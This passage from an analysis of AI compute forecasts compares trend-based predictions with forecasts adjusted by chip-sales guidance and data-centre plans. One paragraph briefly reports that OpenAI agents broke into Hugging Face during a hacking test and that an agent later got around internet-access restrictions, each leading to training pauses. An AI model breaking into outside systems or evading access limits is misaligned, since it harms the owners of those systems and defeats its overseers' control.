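A single year is too short to refute the prediction, though, because the rule delays growth by only about seven weeks in the first year. OpenAI's plans also suggest slightly slower growth. If its internal forecast of "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027 means 12 GW, its power capacity will grow 2.5 times a year, down from 3 times in 2024 and 2025. The size of recent training runs can't settle the question either, because developers can keep making runs larger for a while by moving chips from other uses.

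### Which trend breaks could plans have revealed?

The surge in chip sales in 2023 is the clearest trend break in the record, and a forecaster could have predicted part of it. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's sales rose slowly from about 71,000 H100e in the second quarter of 2022 to 92,000 in the first quarter of 2023. At that pace, they would have reached 118,000 by the end of the year. They instead reached 450,000, so the trend forecast had an error of 1.34, far larger than any other in this comparison.

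On 24 May 2023, Nvidia forecast revenue of about $11 billion for the quarter ending in July, up from $7.2 billion in the previous quarter. It expected most of the increase to come from data-centre chips, which had brought in $4.3 billion. If the whole increase came from these chips, their sales would nearly double. Scaling up the first quarter's 92,000 H100e by the same proportion gives about 170,000 for the second. The actual figure was 212,000, so the error of this adjusted forecast would have been 0.2, compared with 0.75 for the trend forecast.

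So Nvidia's guidance signalled the surge before a trend fitted to past sales could have. The notice was short, because the quarter was already almost a month old, and the guidance did not cover the further doubling by the end of the year. The comparison also relies on estimates in H100e that Epoch AI made in 2026, whereas a forecaster in 2023 would have had to work from revenue.

Supply information could also have helped forecast the end of the surge. Nvidia's and Google's combined sales grew 5.9-fold in the year to the last quarter of 2023. Another year of that growth would have given 3.1 million H100e a quarter, twice the actual 1.5 million. A forecast based on the 2.5-fold expansion in packaging and memory that Dean reports for 2024, and on his 1.35-fold gain in chip efficiency, would have been 1.8 million, an error of 0.17 instead of 0.73. But the forecaster would have needed to know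 the size of the expansion in advance, and Dean was writing after it had happened.

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier in 2025. OpenAI was not short of hardware, since its total compute roughly quadrupled that year. It had chosen to put more work into improving a smaller model after its initial training, instead of starting with another very large one. A forecaster who had known the capacity of every OpenAI data centre would still have expected the training run to grow.

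OpenAI's training pauses in 2026 were also unrelated to construction. In July, its agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the two-week pause in some of its training that followed, and a longer hold, until 28 August, on its largest planned run. In September, OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models after an agent got around restrictions on internet access, the Press Trust of India reported.

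A pause doesn't remove any chips, so it doesn't directly affect forecasts of the record site or the world's stock, but it can affect forecasts of training runs. When training compute grows fivefold a year, a two-week delay makes the largest run on a given date about 6% smaller than the trend, which is too small to notice among the usual differences between models. A six-month delay would make it smaller by a factor of 2.2. The short pause in August was therefore not a trend break. Repeated or much longer pauses could be, and the best warning would come from safety incidents and companies' rules for responding to them.

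### How much a few cases can support

Only five of these comparisons have both a measured outcome and a usable baseline made from information before the outcome:

| Quantity | Baseline | Error of adjusted forecast | Error of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| World stock, end of 2025 | Rebuilt | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Stocks of three companies, end of 2025 | Rebuilt | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| Record site, a year ahead | Rebuilt | 0.05 | 0.20 |
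| Record site, July to December 2026 | Published | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Growth in OpenAI's compute | Published | 0.41 | 0.31 |

The trend was closer in three cases and the adjusted forecast in two, but the first row is effectively a tie. The results fit the idea that known sites help most when forecasting the record site, while spending plans and general supply limits help less. They don't establish it, because the cases overlap too much. Dean's starting figures affect the first two rows, and both record-site results depend on Colossus 2. That leaves about three independent cases, and even if the two methods were equally accurate, one or the other would be closer in all three a quarter of the time.

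Epoch AI also supplied every outcome in the table, and it made some of the forecasts. When it revises its assumptions about chips, both the forecast and the outcome can move in the same direction, which makes the forecast look more accurate than it was. Its uncertainty about the capacity of a record site is a factor of 1.3, or 0.26 in logarithms, larger than the differences between the methods in the table. (The estimate for Colossus 2 should be better than that, because its owner has disclosed the types and numbers of chips.)

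All five outcomes also come from 2025 and 2026, when spending on AI was rising very quickly. An adjustment that slows the trend will usually look bad in such a period, even if it sensibly allowed for risks that didn't materialise. If investors had lost interest in AI in early 2026, Dean's lower forecast and the lead-time rule would probably have been more accurate than their baselines. Nobody has yet been able to test whether forecasters could detect a fall in AI investment earlier from cancelled orders and half-finished buildings than from the trend.
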